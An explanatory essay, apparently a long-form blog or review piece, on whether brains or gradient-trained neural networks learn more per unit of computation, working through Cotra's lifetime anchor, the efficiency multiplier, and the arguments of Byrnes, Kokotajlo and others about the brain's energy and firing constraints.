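# Should brains or gradient-trained networks learn more per unit of computation?

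## What is being compared: learning in a brain and training a network

Human brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strengths of a vast number of connections. A child takes two or three decades to become a competent adult. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, starts with random connection strengths and becomes a fluent writer after weeks or months of training on thousands of chips. Some forecasters estimate how much computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and use the result as a first guess at how much computation it will take to train an AI system with human abilities. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution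 did.

Any such guess needs a correction, because a machine may learn more or less per unit of computation than a brain does. Neither the size nor the direction of the correction is settled.

### Neurons and synapses

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes a typical neuron as having a main body, branching extensions that receive signals (dendrites) and one long projection that sends them (the axon). When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the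 expected size of that change in a single number, the synaptic weight. A brain has somewhere between 1e14 (100 trillion) and 1e15 synapses.

Synaptic weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. This synaptic plasticity is a large part of what "learning" means in a brain, but learning also includes new synapses growing, old ones dying, and neurons changing how they respond to the same input. These processes are not well understood. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, yet Carlsmith reports that as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

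### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

An artificial neural network copies the outline of this arrangement but leaves out most of the biology. Its input is a set of numbers that encode a picture or a piece of text. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple further operation and passes the answer on. Researchers call the adjustable numbers parameters and compare them to synapses. The comparison is loose because a parameter is a single number stored to a known precision, while a synapse is a complex molecular structure whose precision is uncertain. The estimates Carlsmith collected range from as few as two distinguishable strengths to at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 strengths.

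Training sets a network's parameters, rather than a person setting them by hand. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network learning to tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. It starts in a random state and works through a million labeled photos. Each photo leads to a small change in the parameters that makes a correct answer on similar photos more likely. Karnofsky describes this as trial and error, which is a fair first description but understates the process, because the changes aren't random.

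To make the right changes, the training program needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A language model's task is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training loss is the average over the text in the training run.

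The gradient tells the program, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

The program repeats this for many thousands of batches of text. The hard part is finding the gradient, because a large network has billions of parameters and any of them could have contributed to an error at the output. Credit assignment is the task of working out how each parameter contributed. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backward through the network from the output error and computes the exact gradient for every parameter in a single sweep.

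### How much computation a training run takes

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a rate, as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Writers on this subject confuse the two fairly often, which can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a billion.

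A simple rule gives the training computation of a language model. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its parameter count and the amount of training data.) Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. The backward sweep costs about twice that, because at each layer backpropagation has to work out both how the layer's parameters affected the loss and how the layer's inputs did, so that it can pass the error further back. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole run

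C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token puts its training compute at 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP.

The 6ND rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which is small when the network is wide compared with the length of text it handles at once. They also left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla experiments included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Leaving them out can bias estimates for small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still calls 6ND the "familiar expression" and counts the backward pass as twice the computation of the forward pass. These corrections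 hardly matter when estimates for the brain are uncertain by factors of a hundred.

### How much computation a childhood takes

Brains don't come with an operation counter, so forecasters multiply a rate by a time. Cotra supposes that a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s throughout:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP.

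The rate comes from Carlsmith, who multiplied 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse and by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. That gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the chance that it would take more than 1e21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

Carlsmith was estimating how much computation would be enough for a computer with the right software to do what a brain does, not how many operations a brain performs. He warns that no single figure is "equivalent" to a brain. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you can study only one old bridge. With care, you can work out how many bricks would certainly be enough, but not how few a cleverer design would need.

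With his range of rates, the lifetime total is between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP, a spread of a factor of 10,000, with 1e24 in the middle. The choice of end date matters far less. Ending at age 18 instead of 32 would cut the total by slightly less than half, and Cotra notes that starting at conception would make no material difference. The total also covers every second of those years, asleep or awake, and the rate is meant to be large enough for both ordinary signalling and learning. The estimate therefore has no separate figure for learning to compare with the 4N of a network's backward sweep.

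### The efficiency multiplier

The correction now has a precise form:

efficiency multiplier = training computation a machine needs ÷ computation a human brain performs up to adulthood, for comparable ability.

If the brain uses 1e24 FLOP, a machine that needs 1e27 FLOP has a multiplier of 1,000, and one that needs 1e23 FLOP has a multiplier of 0.1. A multiplier above 1 means the machine learns less efficiently than the brain. The name can be misleading because a higher "efficiency" figure means a less efficient machine. Cotra settled on a median of about 1,000.

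The multiplier is defined "for comparable ability", so dividing a training run's compute by the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP gives the multiplier only if the resulting model can do what the person can. GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP is about a third of the lifetime figure, but its multiplier was not 0.3, because GPT-3 couldn't do most of what a competent adult can. People disagree about how to judge comparable ability for a system that has read more than anyone alive and may still fail at something a ten-year-old finds easy.

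Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate also makes the multiplier uncertain, because the two are inversely proportional. Suppose a machine reaches adult ability after 1e25 FLOP. Its multiplier is 10 if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, but 1,000 if the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s.

A claim that machines learn a thousand times less efficiently than brains also needs to specify which machines, because the multiplier changes as algorithms improve. Cotra was asking about the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and engineers have improved on those. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, uses data for 2020 to 2025 in which better algorithms made each unit of computation about three times as productive every year. She had assumed an annual gain of about 30%. If the faster pace holds for the abilities that matter here, which nobody has measured directly, the multiplier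 falls by a factor of three each year.

### Compute, samples and energy

"Efficient" can mean at least three things in this debate, and a learner can be efficient in one sense but not in another. Compute efficiency, which the multiplier compares, is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given ability. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience it needs, and energy efficiency is how little energy it uses.

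Two hypothetical programs learn to tell cats from dogs equally well. Program A trains on 1,000 photos, processing each one 1,000 times. Program B trains on 100,000 photos, processing each one once. Processing a photo once takes 1e9 FLOP in either program. Program A runs on a more efficient chip, which performs 1e12 FLOP per joule, compared with 1e10 for program B's.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
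| Different photos | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Looks in total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Computation | 1e15 FLOP | 1e14 FLOP |
| Energy | 1,000 joules | 10,000 joules |

Program A is a hundred times more sample-efficient and ten times less compute-efficient. It also uses a tenth of the energy, but only because of the chip it runs on.

Something similar happens with real networks. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss with fewer tokens than smaller ones. But each token takes more computation in a larger model, so there is a best model size for any given amount of computation. A model above that size would need even fewer tokens to reach the same loss, but more computation. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a fixed amount of computation reaches a lower loss when it is used to train a very large model that stops well before its loss levels off than when it is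 used to train a smaller model until it stops improving.

Language models train on far more text than any child hears. Cotra estimates that GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed. Yet on the central figures, GPT-3 used less computation to process all that text than one brain performs in one lifetime. The amount of text is strong evidence about sample efficiency, but it bears on the multiplier only with a further argument about how much computation each piece of experience gets. People often overlook this distinction when they argue that language models must be far worse learners because they read so much more than children hear.

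Energy use can mislead in much the same way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which over 1e9 seconds is 2e10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. That is very little energy for 1e24 FLOP, but the energy used per operation depends on the hardware. A brain could use extremely little energy per operation and still waste operations when it learns.

### Anchors, and two opposed intuitions

In this kind of forecast, an anchor is a quantity one can estimate that stands in for a quantity one can't. Cotra wanted to know in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. A forecaster can extend trends in prices and budgets, but in 2020 nobody knew how much computation was needed, because nobody had trained such a model. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organization, describes her method in three steps: start from a biological figure, adjust it in light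 of current machine learning, and decide how much weight to give it. The summary gives two reasons for basing the forecast on computation. Computation can be counted in a standard unit, unlike "data" or "algorithms", and many ideas in the field became competitive only decades later, when researchers had enough computation.

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as one brain does while growing up, or about 1e24 FLOP before any multiplier. Cotra also used five other anchors. The highest, the evolution anchor, counts the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, about 1e41 FLOP. The estimate therefore changes by seventeen orders of magnitude depending on whether one counts the brain's "training" from birth or from the first neurons.

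The same disagreement about when the training began also shapes people's intuitions about the multiplier. One intuition is that engineers have the advantage, so the multiplier could be well below 1. Backpropagation gives them the exact gradient for every parameter, whereas a brain probably has to rely on local learning rules, which change a synapse using only the signals physically available at that synapse. A brain also has slow neurons, runs on 20 watts, and gets only one body and one stream of experience, though it can reactivate some of that experience and learn from it again, a process called replay. Engineers face none of these limits in the same form.

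The other intuition is that brains should learn more per unit of computation. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, so natural selection has had a long time to improve both how brains learn and what they start with. Cotra suggests that babies may arrive with "baked-in priors" about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and the way things move. A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever disposes a learner towards some solutions before it has seen the data. A network that starts from random numbers has to use computation to learn all of that in training, which would push the multiplier above 1.

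Both intuitions can be right. Natural selection may have tuned the brain very well within limits that engineers don't share. The multiplier then depends on whether those limits reduced the brain's learning per unit of computation more than the tuning increased it.

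## How forecasters chose the multiplier

Arguments about the multiplier usually start from Cotra's figure of 1,000. Cotra writes that she settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of about 1,000 times the brain. She gives four reasons for expecting a number well above 1, but none of them provides a way to calculate 1,000.

She made a much smaller correction for running a trained model. She assumed a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP/s, compared with 1e15 for the brain. So she expected that running a machine built with 2020 methods would take ten times a brain's computation, while training it would take a thousand times the computation a brain does during childhood.

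### The range around the median

The figure of 1,000 is the median of a very wide distribution for the multiplier. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a longer tail toward large multipliers. Cotra based the spread on her views about algorithmic progress. She then multiplied this distribution by 1e9 seconds and by her probability distribution for the brain's computing rate.

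Multipliers from 0.01 to 100 million lie within one standard deviation of that median. If the bell curve were symmetric, about 27% of the probability would fall below 1, where the machine learns more efficiently than the brain. The skew changes that percentage somewhat, but Cotra clearly didn't rule out such machines at the outset.

Cotra then removed most of the scenarios that required little computation, for a different reason. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 1e23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, made no adjustment above 1e27, and used a sliding scale in between, so that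 a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its original weight.

This cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, all of it from below 1e27 FLOP. Before the cut, 1e27 was the anchor's median (1,000 times 1e24), so half the original probability lay above that point. That half was unaffected and made up about 70% of what remained. The multiplier used in the forecast therefore had a median above 1,000. The increase was based on what companies hadn't yet built, which is not evidence about how brains learn.

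### Four reasons to go above 1

Cotra's most concrete reason was how much experience the models of the time needed. GPT-3 trained on 100 lifetimes of text, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000. None of these models was anywhere near transformative, and Cotra doubted that scaling up would greatly reduce the data they needed.

As with GPT-3, the amount of experience is a poor guide to the amount of computation. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, or 1e13 seconds, but used only 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of what one brain performs in one lifetime. That is 1e10 FLOP per second of play, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate.

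The appetite for data raises the multiplier only if a future model spends a brain-like amount of computation on each second of experience and still needs just as many seconds. Suppose it does. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP/s and needs GPT-3's 100 lifetimes, or 1e11 seconds, takes

1e16 FLOP/s × 1e11 s = 1e27 FLOP,

which is a multiplier of exactly 1,000. With AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes the multiplier would be 100,000. Cotra doesn't derive her median this way, and the sum leaves out the backward sweep, which would roughly triple it. Still, it is probably the best case for a number near 1,000, and it depends almost entirely on how much data a brain-sized model would need.

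Her next reason was that a larger model needs both more computation per second and more training data. A network that performs ten times as much computation per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, and Cotra assumed that data requirements grow as the parameter count raised to the power 0.8. Making a model ten times larger then means ten times the computation per second for 6.3 times as many seconds, or 63 times as much computation to train it. If a machine needs a model ten times the size of a brain, its disadvantage in training should be well over a factor of ten.

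That reasoning is sound for networks, since C ≈ 6ND implies it when D rises along with N. Using it to compare a network with a brain also assumes that brains follow the same curve. A brain with at least 1e14 synapses and 1e9 seconds of experience doesn't seem to follow it.

Cotra also compared engineering with biology. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, had briefly surveyed problems that both engineers and natural selection have solved, such as filtering blood and capturing sunlight. Cotra took two rules of thumb from his survey. Human-made artefacts use roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts to operate, and roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She suggested that a brain's computing rate is like the energy an organ uses in operation, and that a lifetime's total computation is like the energy it takes to build the organ.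 On that analogy, machines should compare worse with brains in training than in running.

The survey compared kidneys with dialysis machines, for example, on the energy needed to run and to make them. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of around 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys do the same work on half a watt, so the machine uses about 340 times as much energy. For manufacturing, he divided the machine's price among the 15 patients it can serve and converted dollars into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That gave 20,000 kilowatt-hours per patient, compared with about 0.2 to grow a kidney. The ratio is 100,000, which he lowered to nearer 10,000 because much of the price covers things like licensing.

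This is weak evidence, because a price covers wages, patents and profit as well as energy, and a FLOP count includes none of those. The survey also contains only nine comparisons, and their results are mixed. For example, solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but take about 10,000 times as long to pay back what they cost to make. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* is a plan for a more systematic version. The plan was to draw conclusions about AI only as strongly as the pattern held across design problems, which seems the right rule.

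Cotra's remaining reason was that babies may have built-in knowledge of faces, language and physical objects. She suggested that a machine might need extra computation to match them, even if giving it the same knowledge turned out to be fairly easy. Researchers might need some trial and error to find out how to build the knowledge in, or the model might need a constant amount of extra learning at the start to catch up. A constant amount adds to the total instead of multiplying it, so it would hardly matter in a large training run. Cotra wrote only of "somewhat more computation", and as she states it, this reason can't explain much of a factor of 1,000, although a stronger claim about what babies start with could.

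### Why the anchor received only 5% of the weight

Cotra didn't think the lifetime anchor was the right place to start, whatever the multiplier. She gave it a weight of about 5% among the six hypotheses in her overall forecast. She gave 65% in total to three hypotheses that start from a network that takes about ten times as much computation to run as a brain, and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much data it would need.

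Those three hypotheses rest on a simple product:

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra calls the middle term the horizon length, meaning the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It can be a second or less for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to run a business.

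Cotra's central model has 3e14 parameters and runs on 1e16 FLOP/s. If training takes roughly one data point per parameter and each data point lasts just one second, the training run needs 1e16 × 3e14 = 3e30 FLOP. That is about 3,000 times the lifetime anchor's estimate, even after a multiplier of 1,000. Longer horizons widen the gap. Her median estimates for the three hypotheses range from around 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

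She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. A transformative model might be far smaller than a brain, running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, and might learn from data points only 1 to 10 seconds long. With 1e12 parameters, the same rough rule gives 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP for training. But engineers would have to find architectures much more efficient than the brain's, which she saw no strong reason to expect. Alternatively, researchers might keep the large model and, within two to five years, find a way to train it on vastly less data than the trends suggested, but she knew of no plausible way to do this.

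Cotra also doubted the lifetime anchor on economic grounds. It implied a large probability that a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies could afford that, and none had done it. If the anchor were right, investors had badly mispriced the whole industry, and world economic growth was about to jump from around 3% a year to around 30% with no intermediate stage. Cotra expected that AI would already be adding much more economic value if the anchor were right, though she didn't claim that markets are always efficient or progress always smooth.

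Only 5% of Cotra's forecast depends on the multiplier, so the forecast would barely change if someone persuaded her that the multiplier was 10 instead of 1,000. To change the forecast much, an argument about learning efficiency would have to show that trends in the data requirements of neural networks are the wrong guide.

### If the machine runs the brain's own algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made an argument of that kind and concluded that the multiplier should be far below 1. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), he sets out four assumptions on which the argument rests:

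- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm, along with a procedure for using what it has learned.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network. A change of architecture wouldn't turn one into the other.
- People are capable of understanding the algorithm, but nobody yet knows how it works.
- Researchers will eventually figure it out and build transformative AI with it, and nobody will have got there first by an unrelated route.

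Byrnes says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, and he offers no evidence for them. He also acknowledges that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected them when she wrote her report, so the two disagree more about what kind of machine people will build than about efficiency.

If the assumptions hold, most of Cotra's arguments fail. The data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar are irrelevant, because a machine that learns the way a brain does should need about as much experience as a brain does. Scaling trends for gradient-trained networks don't apply to a different kind of system. The argument from money also fails, because no company can spend $1 billion running an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

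Byrnes also objects to the comparison with kidneys and solar panels, arguing that Cotra counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate converts the activity of neurons and synapses into FLOP, the operations that human-made computers perform. The 1e15 FLOP/s therefore already includes any inefficiency in using computer arithmetic to do a neuron's job.

He illustrates this with energy. Suppose a computer performs 5e9 FLOP per joule. (Byrnes later noted that the true figure might be much lower.) Simulating a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s then takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the 20 watts of a real brain. It would be a mistake to raise this estimate to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than biological ones, because the 200 kilowatts is already the figure for a human artefact.

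The energy example is convincing because both figures describe the same simulation. Cotra asked about a different program, one that engineers design and train without knowing how the brain does the same tasks. Such a program could need more FLOP than a simulated brain, just as a badly written program takes more steps than a good one on the same computer. Carlsmith's conversion doesn't account for this, because he asked how much computation would be enough with the right software.

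So the double-counting argument removes only part of the correction. The multiplier should exclude evidence about hardware, such as how many FLOP a chip performs per watt, but still include evidence that engineers' designs do less with each FLOP. It is unclear what dialysis machines could add to that evidence.

### Simulating neurons and skipping them

Byrnes argues that the multiplier should be well below 1. He compares two ways of running a brain's learning algorithm on a computer. The first is to simulate the neurons that carry out the algorithm. This has a multiplier of 1 by definition, if the brain's "computation" means the computation needed to simulate it. The second is to understand the algorithm and write it directly as a program, which should take far less computation.

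A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it did so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes's biological example is the central pattern generator, a circuit of neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons passing a wave of activity around in a loop. A programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace the whole circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

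He adds that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than neurons. A fast processor that does one thing at a time can imitate a slow one that does many things at once, but not vice versa. Engineers can therefore use whole families of methods that a brain can't. Byrnes makes an exception for the first, hastily written versions of a new algorithm. His low multiplier applies a few years later, once people have made the obvious improvements.

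The size of the saving is much harder to estimate. The sine wave is a favourable example because the circuit's job is fixed and has a short description. Much of what an adult brain contains is learned detail, such as the meanings of tens of thousands of words and the look of every street in the neighbourhood, which may have no short description. If that knowledge is stored in a hundred trillion synaptic weights and has no simpler form, a program has to store something comparable and do arithmetic with it. Carlsmith's estimate is also already simpler than a transistor-by-transistor simulation. It allows between 1 and 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, so at the bottom of that range there is little left to simplify in any one synapse. Large savings would have to come from finding that many of the synapses aren't needed.

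Carlsmith's view of his estimate gives Byrnes some support. In his method of counting the brain's mechanisms, Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. A figure chosen because it is probably enough is also likely to be somewhat too big, so a good program might need less computation.

Byrnes's multiplier also differs from Cotra's in that it applies to an algorithm nobody has written, rather than to neural networks trained by gradient descent with 2020 methods. A very low value for that algorithm shows at most that learning could take little computation. It doesn't set an upper limit on how much computation gradient-trained networks need.

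### Dialysis machines and the algorithms of 2020

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, objected that Cotra used things like dialysis machines, solar panels and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip to estimate how far the machine learning of 2020 lagged behind the brain. Most of those comparisons have little to do with the state of learning algorithms in 2020, and they would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. The piece's writer, the blogger Scott Alexander, said he hadn't heard this objection before. He repeated it in *Open Thread 422* (2026) and asked whether everyone had missed it.

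Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra's estimate as "~2.5 OOM worse", give or take 1, where OOM means order of magnitude. This matches the middle of the range from Christiano's survey, which he summarised as showing that human artefacts are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts. Cotra discussed the survey in Part 1 of her report, where she worked out the computation needed to run a transformative model. She used 1 order of magnitude for running a model and 3 for training one, so the quoted figure appears to describe how far engineering lags behind biology in general rather than either of those quantities.

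The objection is a good one, because the multiplier is supposed to apply to a particular year. Even at the slow rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed, about 30% a year, the computation needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 190 over twenty years. A method that gives the same multiplier for 2000, 2020 and 2040 can therefore be right for at most one of those years.

The graphics chip is a partial exception. A desktop processor from 2000 performed about 5e8 FLOP/s on 20 watts, while the V100, the chip in Christiano's survey, performs about 5e13 on 300 watts. The V100 therefore does more than 6,000 times as many operations per joule, so the answer would have been very different in 2000. But this is a hardware gain, and under Byrnes's double-counting argument, hardware gains don't belong in a multiplier that counts FLOP.

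The objection does not apply to the data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar. These were facts about leading systems in 2019 and 2020, and a forecaster who repeated the exercise in another year would get different numbers. Without the artefact comparison, Cotra's case for a large multiplier rests mainly on how much experience those models needed and on the assumption that a much larger model would need at least as much.

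### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that even if the brain learns far more efficiently than anything engineers can build, this is almost no evidence that a machine with human abilities would be very hard to build. Evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient designs, even where a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. The brain would therefore look intricate and efficient whether or not there was an easy way to get the same abilities.

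Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Once engines were powerful enough for their weight, a fairly crude machine could fly. A nineteenth-century forecaster would have done better to compare the power and weight of engines with those of birds than to assume that engineers first had to understand the intricacies of birds, such as how they stay up for a long time without flapping their wings. Kokotajlo takes this as weak evidence that the computation of one human brain over one human lifetime is a reasonable milestone for AI, much as a bird's power-to-weight ratio was for aircraft.

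The analogy is less informative about the size of the multiplier. Natural selection wasn't minimizing the computation in a childhood. A longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces, and extra brain tissue requires more food, so the balance that suits an animal may not get the most learning out of each operation. This is a reason to think engineers could do better than the brain on this measure. But natural selection wasn't minimizing the energy use of kidneys alone either, and kidneys are still far more energy-efficient than dialysis machines.

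Kokotajlo's argument is therefore compatible with a multiplier of 1,000. It counts against treating such a number as a barrier, because people who can't match a natural design's efficiency can often spend more to make up for it. According to Byrnes, Cotra estimated that 1e24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. At that price, a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would cost $10 billion to train, a huge but not impossible sum for one model.

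## Limited energy and slow, noisy neurons

Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, because animals have to get it from food, but under little pressure to save computation. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, or roughly 20 watts. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) puts the share close to 50% for infants. Neurons are slower and less reliable than transistors, partly because speed and reliability take energy.

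One of the two intuitions about the multiplier is that limited energy and slow, noisy neurons are handicaps that engineers can avoid. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that tight limits on energy and bandwidth instead pushed brains towards concise codes, which capture the structure of a situation with few signals and which today's networks lack. A limit affects the multiplier only if it changed how many operations the brain needs to learn something, not just how much energy each operation takes.

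### Where the energy goes

Neurons use 75–80% of the brain's energy, and supporting cells called glia use the rest. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* attributes 44% of the neurons' share to transmission at synapses, 16% to firing spikes, 15% to holding the membrane at its resting voltage, and the remaining 25% to housekeeping.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget differently, counting a neuron's combining of its inputs as computation and the delivery of signals to other neurons as communication. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Their first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less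 than 0.2 watts*, had a ratio of communication to computation of just over 20. The ratio depends on the accounting, but communication uses far more energy than computation in both versions.

Computer chips can also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much.

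Moving data adds nothing to a FLOP count. A brain that saves energy by keeping its wires short, or by storing each weight at the synapse that uses it, still performs the same number of operations. Sending fewer spikes does lower the count in Carlsmith's estimate, which includes operations only when a spike reaches a synapse.

### Efficiency per joule and per FLOP

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours it took to train GPT-3, and attributes the gap to differences in how the two process information. Watts measure power and megawatt-hours measure energy, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours over 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 took about 180 times as much energy as a brain uses in that time.

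| | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | Training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2e10 joules | 2e10 joules | 3.6e12 joules |
| Computation | 1e24 FLOP | 1e22 FLOP | 3e23 FLOP |
| FLOP per joule | 5e13 | 5e11 | 8e10 |

If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs three times as much computation as GPT-3's training run did, using less than a hundredth of the energy. Hardware then accounts for the whole energy gap, because the brain performs about 600 times as many operations per joule. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, hardware accounts for only a factor of 6, and GPT-3's training used 30 times as much computation as the brain. The energy figures are the same in both cases, so they don't show which estimate is right. They also don't account for GPT-3 being able to do much less than an adult.

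Newer chips have narrowed the hardware gap. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it uses for comparison fall below this range, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it.

A person talking at 200 words per minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and language models on recent chips can use less. This is possible only through batching, in which a chip handles many inputs at once and spreads the energy used to fetch each parameter across them all. Batching reduces the energy per word but not the number of FLOP. A brain can't answer hundreds of unrelated questions at once, so it can't save energy this way.

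Synapses show more directly how efficiency per joule can conflict with efficiency per operation. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* describes neurons that respond weakly to incoming signals, which saves energy but loses some information that a stronger response would transmit. Weak and strong responses count as the same number of FLOPs, so a synapse that transmits the most information per joule transmits less per operation than it could.

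Physics limits how much a brain can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy used this kind of limit in one of its four methods for estimating the brain's computing rate. But the limit is millions of times higher than the central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, so it hardly narrows the multiplier.

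### Mostly silent neurons

Olin-Ammentorp uses an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second. Neurons can fire at up to about 1,000 spikes per second, so their top speed doesn't explain the low average. Limited energy is a more likely reason. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* calculates that the energy supply of a rat's grey matter can support an average of about 4 spikes per second, or 6.8 if spikes are as efficient as those of mouse cortical neurons.

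Neurons that rarely fire save computation as well as energy. A standard artificial network uses every parameter at every step. If a brain with 1e14 synapses did the same every 10 milliseconds, with one multiplication and one addition per synapse, it would perform 2e16 FLOP/s. If it performs those two operations only when a spike arrives, at 0.7 spikes per second, it needs 1.4e14 FLOP/s, about 140 times less.

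This is the best argument for the view that scarcity made brains economical. A saving on that scale would considerably raise the multiplier for a network that uses all its parameters all the time, if the few spikes carry most of the information that constant activity would. Nobody knows how close they come to doing so. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites Levy and Calvert's ratio as a reason for the brain to represent an image with a few neurons firing vigorously instead of many firing weakly.

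Energy may also limit wiring. UChicago News describes a model that included the energy used to send spikes and maintain synapses. In this model, the density of synapses fell as the network gained neurons.

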